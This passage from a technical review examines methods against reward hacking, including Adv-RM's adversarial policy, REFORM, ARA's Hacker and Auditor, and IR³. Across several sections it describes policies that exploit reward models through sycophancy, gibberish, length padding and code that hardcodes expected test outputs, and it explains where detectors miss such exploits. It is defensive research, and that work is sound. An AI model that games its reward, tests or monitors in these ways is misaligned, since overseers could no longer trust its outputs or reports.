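APO, SPIN and SGALM take their rejected answers from a model being trained to write good ones. Most of those answers are ordinary and seldom expose a reward model's worst mistakes. In the earlier example, the overrated answer C made up only 2% of what the model wrote. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy to look for overrated answers. The method, Adv-RM, rewards this adversarial policy when the reward model under attack (the target) scores an answer high and a second reward model scores it low. Adv-RM then adds these answers to the preference data as rejected answers and retrains the target.

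### The reward for fooling one model

Let $r_1$ be the target's score and $r_2$ the second model's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the prompt, meaning answers from the model that the adversarial policy started from. The adversarial policy's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y) & \text{if } r_1(x, y) > T(x), \\ r_1(x, y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

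Bukharin and colleagues chose $\lambda$ from 8, 10 and 12. They say $C$ ensures that a failed attack always gets less reward than a successful one, which requires $C$ to be a large positive number. But their appendix sets $C = -25$, and subtracting $-25$ adds 25 points to the reward for every failed attack. The table shows the calculation for three invented answers, with $\lambda = 10$ and $T(x) = 0$.

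| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Reward with $C = 25$ | Reward with $C = -25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools only the target | 1 | -2 | 21 | 21 |
| Both models like it | 2 | 2 | -18 | -18 |
| Both models dislike it | -1 | -3 | -26 | 24 |

Taken literally, the appendix would give the highest reward to an answer that fools nobody. The training curves show the target's score rising while the second model's falls, so the code presumably added $-25$ and only the notation is wrong. Even with the right sign, "always" is slightly too strong, because an answer just above the threshold gets less reward than one just below it if the second model scores the former more than about 2.5 standard deviations above average.

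$\lambda$ is large because disagreement alone doesn't make an answer bad. If the two models score one answer 4 and 1, and another 1 and -2, the gap is 3 both times, but the first answer is probably good and the models differ only on how good. With $\lambda = 10$, the first answer gets -6 and the second gets 21.

An ablation on a simulated task tested these parts. The full method succeeded on 93% of prompts, the version with equal weights on the two models succeeded on 16%, and the version without the threshold succeeded on none. The last version probably failed because, without a threshold, the answer in the table's third row would earn $-1 + 30 = 29$, so the policy does best by writing text that both models score low.

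### From attacks to preference pairs

The adversarial policy starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and trains by reinforcement learning with four answers per prompt. Bukharin and colleagues collect the answers it writes during training and keep those that pass two tests. First, the target must score the answer above $T(x)$. Second, the gap $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ must have a z-score above 1.96, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, with both statistics computed over ordinary answers. If the gaps of ordinary answers follow a normal distribution, about 2.5% of those answers would pass the second test.

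Each answer that passes becomes the rejected half of a new pair, and an ordinary answer to the same prompt becomes the chosen half. The chosen answer must score above the average for ordinary answers, which screens out poor ones, but below the adversarial answer, so the target scores the rejected answer higher in every new pair.

The researchers add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. They then attack the new model in the same way, add the pairs they find and train again. They stop after two rounds because their attack no longer works.

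The labels on these pairs depend on the second reward model being right, and nobody checks them. If that model underrates a good answer, the answer can pass both tests, and training on the new pair passes the mistake on to the target. It is also hard to interpret a search that finds nothing, because the search comes up empty once the target gives low scores to the same answers as the second model, whether or not those scores are deserved.

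### How many of the errors were real

Bukharin and colleagues first tested the attack in a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the answer above average while the answer's gold reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Adv-RM succeeded on every held-out prompt. Ordinary over-optimisation, in which a policy trained against the target for three times as long as was useful, succeeded on 1.3% of prompts. Many of that policy's answers were still good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never succeeded.

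They then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners. The attacker had 8 billion parameters, while the largest target had 340 billion. Four annotators compared 50 pairs for each method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also judged pairs for 128 prompts, and their verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. The table shows how often each judge confirmed that the answer the target scored higher was worse.

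| Target and attack | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, over-optimisation | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Skywork 27B, Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, over-optimisation | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B, Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B, over-optimisation | 18% | 23% | 19% |
| Nemotron 340B, Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |

With 50 pairs, the standard error on the human figures is about five points, so the gap between 83% and 79% could easily be chance. The annotators could also rate two answers as similar, so an answer from an unconfirmed attack isn't necessarily good.

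The errors were crude and differed between reward models. Skywork gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron 70B to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron 340B to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, and attacks transferred only weakly between Skywork and the Nemotron models. Developers therefore can't expect pairs from someone else's reward model to expose the errors in their own.

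Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, less than a third of the human rate. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks can also fool language-model judges. Such a judge may overlook a patch of gibberish in a long, otherwise sensible answer more easily than a missing answer. The judge and this target also belong to the same model family and may share weaknesses. A team that relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that this reward model was fairly robust.

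### When disagreement means low quality

The method assumes that an answer on which two reward models strongly disagree is probably bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in the simulation with two reward models trained on the same data in a different order. The correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was -0.70 on the adversarial answers but only -0.05 on ordinary answers, where disagreement barely predicted quality.

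This affects the more common way to use several reward models, which is to score each answer with all of them and train on the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This penalty is one way to implement the cautious score $\hat r - \lambda s$ that Liu, Shi and Sun describe. If disagreement is nearly unrelated to quality among ordinary answers, the penalty mostly adds noise until the policy has drifted far enough to find exploits. Adv-RM uses disagreement only to select extreme cases, where it is informative, and leaves it out of the policy's reward.

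### What the new pairs did for training

The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human comparisons, with and without the adversarial pairs, and used them to train policies. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps and then got worse. The policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary one did.

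In the simulation, the peak gold reward improved only slightly. Most of the benefit came later, when over-optimisation was lowering the ordinary run's quality. A developer who can tell when to stop training would therefore gain much less than one who can't. But knowing when to stop requires a trusted measure of quality during training, which is often missing.

The reward model's benchmark score would not have predicted this. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%: it gained about three points on hard chat questions and lost one on easy ones. Like other ordinary test data, RewardBench contains few of the answers that an optimised policy eventually finds.

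Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for conventional training. Training a reward model takes 32 GPU-hours, and training a policy, adversarial or not, takes 192. Two rounds of attack and retraining therefore add $2 \times (192 + 32) = 448$ GPU-hours. These account for the whole difference, so the 672 GPU-hours don't include training the second reward model, which would add at least another 32 for developers who don't already have one.

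Performance in the simulation was best with around 1,000 adversarial pairs and worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too alike, so using many of them causes overfitting. This is plausible because a policy trained by reinforcement learning tends to repeat a successful trick. The result also suggests that the method fixes a few serious errors per round instead of improving the reward model overall.

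### Errors that both reward models share

If both models overrate the same bad answer, Adv-RM will not report it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss such errors, but the formula implies something worse. Suppose each model's score is the true quality $u$, plus an error $s$ that the two models share, plus an error $o_1$ or $o_2$ of its own. Then

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = o_1 - \lambda\, o_2 - (\lambda - 1)(u + s).$$

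With $\lambda = 10$, the adversarial policy loses nine points for every point of shared error, so it learns to avoid exploits that fool both models, just as it learns to avoid good answers. An answer of either kind could produce the second row of the earlier table, which earns -18.

Two reward models trained on the same data are likely to share errors, because both inherit the labellers' mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't end it, because in some cases all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model.

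That is a reason to choose a second model with a different training history. For the three public targets, Bukharin and colleagues partly did this by using a different reward model from the one under attack. In the simulation, the two models differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared more errors, although the attack still found many that only one of them made.

Running an ensemble of large reward models takes a lot of computation, and *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews alternatives that need less. One gives a single network several output layers, each acting as a reward model. Another gives each ensemble member its own small set of extra weights, and this resisted reward hacking better in a direct comparison. A third averages the weights of reward models trained under different conditions, which leaves only one model to run. These designs save computation by sharing more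 between members, so they seem unlikely to reduce the errors that members have in common.

Other methods need no second reward model. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) uses only the target's score to search for high-scoring text that isn't language, and is therefore clearly low quality. This avoids the shared blind spot, but only for errors involving nonsense. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, instead train a detector on the target's internal states. In mathematics, labels can depend on whether a step is actually valid, so a misjudgment shared by two models doesn't affect them. The generator in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), for example, earns reward when it changes a correct reasoning step into a wrong one that the reward model still calls correct.

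### Answers borrowed from other prompts

Taking rejected answers from elsewhere in the dataset is much less work. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this to stop a reward model from relying on features such as length or bold type, which it can learn to reward regardless of the prompt.

The method shuffles the dataset twice, so that each prompt receives the chosen and rejected answers of two other prompts. Each prompt then has six answers, which make 15 possible pairs. One is the original pair. Eight pair one of the prompt's own answers with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer is labeled the winner. The remaining six pair two borrowed answers and are labeled ties. For example, the student who asked about a late assignment might get a long, neatly formatted recipe as a borrowed answer. The recipe loses to both the polite answer and the rude one. It ties with any other borrowed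 answer, even a much shorter one, so these pairs don't reward length.

Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much. Liu and colleagues therefore ran their original reward model on half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, with 0.5 as the correct value for a tie. About a third of the pairs they checked met this threshold, which increased the dataset from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The filter makes the method mildly adversarial because it selects pairs the current model gets wrong, but the method doesn't write new text to fool the model.

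The reward model was based on Google's Gemma-2-9b-it. Its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat questions and from 78.5% to 83.9% on safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues think mathematics and code are less affected by irrelevant features to begin with.

They also used each reward model to label answers for DPO and compared the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against GPT-4's. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%, and answers became 29% shorter. Most of the adjusted gain therefore comes from winning about as often with much shorter answers. That is still useful, but ODIN, a method that targets length directly, achieved most of it, with an adjusted rate of 48.3%. The ties added little,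 since the adjusted rate was 51.7% without them.

The labels are correct only if even the original rejected answer suits its prompt better than any borrowed answer. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that a language model usually wrote the rejected answer for that prompt. Safety data may be an exception. If the original rejected answer gives dangerous instructions and the borrowed one is a generic refusal, the refusal is arguably better, but the rule labels it as rejected. The improvement in safety accuracy suggests that such cases did little harm overall.

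*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls this kind of augmentation coarse and proposes pairs that change specific attributes of an answer. Bukharin and colleagues' results partly support this criticism. None of the borrowed answers they tried as attacks fooled the target, because it could already recognise off-topic answers. But borrowed answers were a strong baseline as training data, and Adv-RM's main improvement over them was keeping training stable for longer. Bukharin and colleagues note that developers can use both methods.

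### Letting the reward model guide the search

Adv-RM trains a policy to find reward model errors. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses the reward model to steer an existing policy, one token at a time. Its method, REFORM, looks for both bad answers with high scores and good answers with low ones.

To find a good answer with a low score, it starts with a policy trained on the preference data. At each position, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens $v$. The search picks the one with the lowest value of

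$$r\big(x, [y_{<i}, v]\big) - \alpha \log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency counts. The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, but minimising that expression would favour the least likely tokens, so the sign should be negative here. For a bad answer with a high score, the search runs in reverse. The policy is now one trained on the same data with every label flipped, and the search picks tokens that raise the score. Scoring unfinished answers is a shortcut, because the reward model was built to judge complete ones.

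REFORM applies this search to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be the most influential. It keeps a new good answer only if the reward model scores it below the original rejected answer, and a new bad answer only if the model scores it above the original chosen answer. On the HH data, this increased the training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while adding borrowed answers, as in RRM, increased it to 340,296. REFORM's increase is exactly two new pairs for each selected pair, which is what we would expect if the filter had removed nothing, so the true increase may be smaller.

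REFORM labels an answer good or bad according to which policy wrote it, without checking it against a second reward model. It assumes that a well-trained policy's answer stays good while the search pushes its score down. This assumption is doubtful in some of the published examples. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The original chosen answer suggests glitter, and the rejected one suggests dirt or cat litter. The search produced a rambling refusal full of misspellings, which the reward model scored at -3.6, against 0.7 for the cat litter answer. REFORM counts this as a mistake by the reward model and trains it to rank the refusal higher. That would be sensible for a dangerous request, but many people would also prefer the cat litter answer here.

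After retraining, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Both falls are within the margin of error for 512 test examples each. Pathmanathan and Huang then padded answers with extra words, and capitalised, repeated or misspelled harmful words. On average, the REFORM model lost less accuracy than either the ordinary model or the one with borrowed answers, although it did slightly worse on capitalisation. Policies trained with it were about as readable as before and somewhat less harmful according to Gemini.

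REFORM also gives the clearest evidence for retraining from scratch, as Adv-RM does. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead fine-tuned the existing reward model on only the new pairs, its accuracy on BeaverTails dropped to 51.5%, barely better than chance. Training only on its own mistakes apparently made the model forget what it had previously gotten right. Penalizing changes to its internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

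### Training against several attacks at once

A reward model trained to resist one attack may remain vulnerable to others, and Bukharin and colleagues tested theirs mainly against new rounds of their own attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to another. They treat both reward models and search engines' ranking models as systems that score text.

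For their attacks, they need neither a judge nor a second reward model. Random typos or an unrelated sentence shouldn't improve an answer, so any increase in its score counts as an error. If $y'$ is the damaged version of $y$, training adds the penalty

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x, y') - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

to the usual loss, where $w$ sets its weight. An increase of half a point costs $0.25w$, and a decrease costs nothing. The damage may consist of typos and misplaced words, of token swaps chosen with the reward model's own gradients (HotFlip), or of an inserted sentence. A further method perturbs the numerical representations of the tokens directly, in the direction that most increases the loss. The combined version uses all four.

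The researchers tested each reward model on 100 prompts with three rejected answers each. The attacker had up to 512 editing steps, with 256 candidates per step, to raise a rejected answer's score above the chosen answer's. In the last column, success means that inserting a sentence raised the chosen answer's score.

| Training | Typos succeed | HotFlip succeeds | Plausible word swaps succeed | Inserted sentence succeeds |
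|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| HotFlip only | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences only | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

HotFlip training gave good protection against typos but very little against inserted sentences. The combined version was best or equal best in every column. Even so, an attack that swapped in plausible words suggested by another language model nearly always succeeded, though it needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. All these attacks were allowed many steps, which makes them look stronger than they would under a tighter limit, so the number of steps needed is the fairer measure of progress. Average accuracy on ordinary preference tests barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%.

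Tamber and colleagues also trained policies with the ordinary and the combined reward models. With an 8-billion-parameter policy and the weaker of two KL penalties, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the policy trained with the combined reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The differences are statistically significant but modest. The policies trained with the combined reward model also stayed closer to their starting point, which is consistent with fewer exploits.

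A more strongly trained reward model predicted held-out preferences worse than the ordinary one, yet its policies still beat those from the ordinary model.

These attacks find errors that involve damaged text. They can't find a fluent, false answer that a reward model prefers to a true one, because neither answer is an edited version of the other. Adv-RM could find such an answer if the second reward model gave it a low score.

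### Asking people about disputed cases

The idea behind Adv-RM is older than its use with language models. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, observed that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is static and can't respond. They suggested a reward agent that searches for situations the system rates as high-reward but a human labels as low-reward, and they compared this to a generative adversarial network. They also suggested combining several reward functions, but warned that some bad behaviour might affect all of them in a correlated way. Their reward agent relies on human labels, so it doesn't need a second model to identify bad answers.

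Results from Bukharin and colleagues suggest that human checks of the training pairs would be worthwhile, although they object that human labelling in this scheme would be expensive and difficult. Annotators failed to confirm 21% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B. The method needs only about 1,000 training pairs per round. If the same share of those had doubtful labels, a human check could remove about 210 of them. Checking all 1,000 pairs at three minutes each would take 50 hours.

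Checking Adv-RM's pairs wouldn't uncover errors that both reward models share, because the search avoids them. To find those errors, developers could over-optimise a policy against the target alone and ask people to compare its highest-scoring answers with ordinary ones. In the tests on the three public reward models, people disagreed with the target on about one such pair in five. Finding 200 errors this way would take roughly 1,000 comparisons, against 200 to 250 with Adv-RM, but could turn up some that no second reward model would have flagged.

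*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses a similar approach in simulated control tasks. In traffic, for example, a reward for high average speed can lead vehicles to block a motorway's on-ramp. The method trains a policy on the flawed reward, collects comparisons of that policy's behaviour with a reference policy's, and learns a correction to add to the reward. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

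A comparison that contradicts the reward doesn't show whether the bad behaviour scored too high or the good behaviour too low. The loss favours lowering the bad behaviour's score, because reward hacking usually exploits scores that are too high. Where the original reward already matched the comparison, the loss keeps the correction close to zero. This preserves the parts of the reward that were already correct, whereas REFORM could preserve them only by retraining on all the data.

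The method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. But a formula simulated the human verdicts, and the tasks didn't involve language. Human labels also help only with errors that people can recognise. Annotators can easily see that an answer repeats the question or lacks punctuation, but a persuasive false answer may fool them as it fooled the original labellers.

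## Detecting exploitative answers and filtering preference pairs

A discriminator can also act as a filter, flagging answers that exploit the reward model or pairs with the wrong label so that developers can drop them or give them less weight. Every such filter misses some bad examples and rejects some good ones. The misses matter more once developers train a policy against the filter, because training reinforces whatever gets through.

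### A Hacker and an Auditor

Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), which Beigi and colleagues introduced in February 2026, keeps the reward model fixed and trains two other models. The Hacker is a language model that searches for answers the reward model overrates. The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability $A(x, y)$ that an answer is genuine rather than exploitative. Its only input is the reward model's last internal representation of the answer, the 4,096 numbers from which the reward model computes its score. These numbers hold more information than the score, so the Auditor may be able to tell apart two answers with the same reward.

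The Hacker trains with PPO and a KL penalty to maximise

$$r(x, y) + \lambda \log A(x, y), \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

The Hacker loses 0.05 points if the Auditor assigns its answer a 90% probability of being genuine, and 2.3 points if the probability is 1%.

The Auditor's genuine examples are the preferred answers in the preference dataset, which the researchers also checked against each task's own measure of success. Exploitative examples are harder to get, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are simply good. ARA therefore compares each Hacker answer $y_h$ with the preference pair for the same prompt. With $h_w$, $h_l$ and $h_h$ as the internal representations of the chosen answer, the rejected answer and the Hacker's answer, it computes

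$$S = (1 - C)\,G, \qquad C = \cos\big(h_h - h_l,\; h_w - h_l\big), \qquad G = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x, y_h) - r(x, y_w)}{|r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)|}\right).$$

$G$ measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the chosen one. $C$ is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the chosen one. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the chosen answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 3.5, so $G$ is 1.5. If $C$ is 0.9, $S$ is only 0.15 and the Hacker's answer is probably just better. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 1.2 and the Hacker's answer becomes an exploitative example.

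This rule can't detect an exploit that lies along the preference direction. If the chosen answer was preferred because it was longer, an absurdly long answer may have a $C$ close to 1. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't address faults in the preference data itself, which would include errors by misled annotators.

The two models have to improve at similar speeds. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five Hacker updates. After that, it trains only when its average confidence in recent Hacker answers exceeds 0.5, meaning that Hacker answers are getting past it. To keep the Auditor from forgetting old exploits, the method stores 1,000 earlier answers that got past it, much as the SPIN variants store past opponents.

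### How well the Auditor detects exploits

The researchers tested ARA on three kinds of exploit. Sycophancy is the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length bias is the tendency to write longer answers. Code gaming is the share of programs that exploit visible tests, such as by hardcoding the expected outputs. The table shows how the choice of exploitative examples affected the Auditor and the policies (Llama-3.1-8B) later trained with it. AUC is the probability that the Auditor scores a random genuine answer above a random exploit. It is averaged over the three tasks, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

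| Exploitative examples | AUC | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.58 | 49.2% | 238 | 39.6% |
| Chosen by $1 - C$ alone | 0.70 | 41.0% | 181 | 25.8% |
| All Hacker answers | 0.74 | 40.3% | 186 | 27.9% |
| Chosen by $G$ alone | 0.78 | 38.1% | 169 | 21.7% |
| Oracle: exploits verified by the task's true measure | 0.80 | 37.2% | 163 | 19.8% |
| Full method, $S = (1 - C)G$ | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

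The full method outperformed the oracle by 0.02. This gap could be noise, or it could arise because the method favours exploits with very high rewards, which may be the most useful ones to train on. Excess reward accounts for most of the method's performance, and the direction adds about 0.04. On a test set built so that exploits lay along the preference direction and genuine answers didn't, the full method's AUC fell only to 0.79, while that of a detector using the direction alone dropped to 0.43.

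A separate test used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The reward model scored the two groups almost the same, averaging 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21.

Beigi and colleagues also report error rates that are too low to be consistent with their AUCs. For sycophancy, the Auditor misclassified 6.8% of one group and 8.6% of the other. Any detector with those error rates has an AUC of at least $0.932 \times 0.914 = 0.85$, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.89 for both length and code, where the reported AUCs are 0.79 and 0.84. The error rates must come from an easier test set, so the AUCs are safer to rely on.

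The genuine answers in the Auditor's training data come from a dataset and the exploits come from the Hacker, so the Auditor can score well partly by recognising who wrote an answer. The researchers drew the prompts for both groups from the same source, but this doesn't prevent the problem. The Auditor's effect on a policy is better evidence that it detects more than authorship, because the policy's answers come from neither the dataset nor the Hacker.

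### Training a policy with the Auditor

In the second stage, the Hacker is no longer needed. A new policy trains with PPO on the reward

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x, y) = r(x, y) \cdot A(x, y)^{\gamma},$$

with the Auditor frozen and $\gamma$ set to 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. At $\gamma = 2$, an answer that the Auditor rates 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one that it rates 0.21 keeps 4%.

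The formula works only if rewards are positive. An answer with a reward of $-2$ and an Auditor score of 0.2 would get $-0.08$, so looking suspicious would raise its reward. Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero point arbitrary, so developers need to rescale the rewards before applying the formula. The reported rewards of around 0.9 suggest that Beigi and colleagues rescaled theirs.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much each component contributed. Helpfulness is a score, and the last column is the share of programs that passed tests hidden from the policy.

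| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
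| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA removed most of the sycophancy that PPO had added while keeping nearly all of the helpfulness. Results were similar for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which turns the exploits into ordinary preference data, helped less than using the Auditor. On code gaming, this retraining did 4.1 points better than Adv-RM, which retrains the reward model on answers that two reward models disagree about, but 13.9 points worse than ARA. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and used GPT-4 to label which programs were gaming.

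When one ablation used the gated reward for the Hacker too, the share of the Hacker's answers that were real exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. Beigi and colleagues explain that good answers also get a high gated reward, so the Hacker learns to write them instead. But good answers also get a high reward under the Hacker's usual logarithmic penalty, so the size of the penalty probably matters more. With a reward of 5 and an Auditor score of 0.21, an exploit still gets 4.2 under the logarithmic penalty but only 0.2 under the gate with $\gamma = 2$. The logarithmic penalty therefore lets the Hacker keep writing exploits that the Auditor already partly recognises, and these become new training examples.

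### Transfer between code gaming and sycophancy

The sycophancy rate of a Hacker trained only on code gaming rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its training didn't reward agreement. Training only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues conclude that exploitation generalises across tasks. But they measured the rise in sycophancy from the model before any reinforcement learning, so some of it could come from reinforcement learning on code in general. Training a Hacker on the same programming tasks with a reward it couldn't exploit would show how much.

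Detection transferred less well. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect length exploits, and vice versa, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. The AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62 for transfer between code gaming and either of the other two. An exploit can therefore spread to a task where the detector does little better than chance.

Although detection was close to chance, an Auditor trained on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, and one trained on code reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 54.8%. Part of the reduction may therefore come from a general weakening of the reward. An ordinary KL penalty, which detects nothing, reduced code gaming to 47.9% and sycophancy to 57.6% on the same model (Llama-2-7B). An Auditor trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on each as one trained on that task alone.

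### Splitting a recovered reward

ARA needs access to the reward model's internal states. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from a finished policy instead, using only answers from that policy and from the model before preference training. They show a network five answers to one prompt, one from the finished policy and four from the earlier model, and train it to pick out the finished policy's answer. In theory, the score it learns for an answer is

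$$\hat r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Learning who wrote an answer was a side effect that harmed the reward model in APO, but this method does it deliberately because preference training produced the difference between the two models. When the researchers trained policies on five known reward models, the recovered rewards ranked answers much as the originals did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89.

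They then use a sparse autoencoder to express the network's last internal layer as a sum of features, only a few of which are active for any one answer. The score is a linear function of that layer, so each feature raises or lowers it by a specific amount. Using about 100 to 500 known exploits, they flag a feature if its average contribution on the exploits is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level.

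For example, a feature for needless caveats might usually add 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but add 0.4 on exploits. That is three standard deviations above normal, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, might add 1.2 on exploits. It contributes more to the exploits' scores than the caveat feature does, but the method does not flag it because it is only 0.4 standard deviations above normal. The flagged features add up to $\hat r_{\text{hack}}$ and the rest to $\hat r_{\text{clean}}$. For a policy with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which covered verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding with lists.

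The filter draws 16 answers to each prompt from the finished policy and picks the one with the highest $\hat r_{\text{clean}} - \hat r_{\text{hack}}$. It keeps that answer only if $\hat r_{\text{hack}}$ is below a set limit. The policy is then fine-tuned on the kept answers. This method relies on the policy sometimes answering without the exploit. If all 16 answers to a prompt exploit the reward, the filter removes the prompt from the training data.

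In one test, the policy was so cautious that it refused 23.4% of harmless requests. Filtering reduced this to 11.5%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 89.8% to 90.2%. Reinforcement learning that subtracts the hacking part from the reward did better, refusing 8.2% of harmless requests and 91.2% of harmful ones, but it took 20 to 50 GPU-hours, compared with 5 to 10 for filtering.

As a detector, the hacking part of the score had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. Its AUCs are higher than ARA's, but the test sets differ, and IR³ starts with labelled exploits, so it can find only the kinds that developers already know about. A search like the Hacker's could supply other kinds if someone checked them.

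### Filtering human labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) noted that 20% to 40% of preference pairs in common use have labels that don't match the ground truth. They trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO and used an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward, so that they could add known amounts of noise. When the noise rate was below 30%, adding another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of the labels wrong, the trained model beat the model it started from slightly more than half the time.

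Their filter kept a pair only if its confidence, $\sigma\big(r^*(x, y_w) - r^*(x, y_l)\big)$ with gold reward $r^*$, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, it discarded over half the pairs and still improved the policy, as long as the labeling errors fell mostly on pairs whose answers were similar in quality. At 0.99, it left too few pairs and made the policy worse. The filter didn't help at all when labels were flipped completely at random.

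That last result is specific to this filter. As written, the formula would catch every flipped label, because the recorded winner would have the lower gold reward and the confidence would be below 0.5. But the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs didn't change, so the filter presumably used only the gap between the two answers' gold rewards, not the recorded label. Random flips are as common among clear-cut pairs as among close ones, so dropping the close ones doesn't lower the error rate. A filter that compares each label with a trained discriminator's prediction could catch random flips.

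### What a filter keeps and loses

Suppose 200 of 1,000 preference pairs are mislabeled. A discriminator flags 80% of the mislabeled pairs (its sensitivity) and keeps 90% of the correctly labeled ones (its specificity). It removes 160 mislabeled pairs and 80 correctly labeled ones, so a third of the pairs it discards were correctly labeled. That leaves 720 correctly labeled pairs and 40 mislabeled ones, and the error rate falls from 20% to 5.3%.

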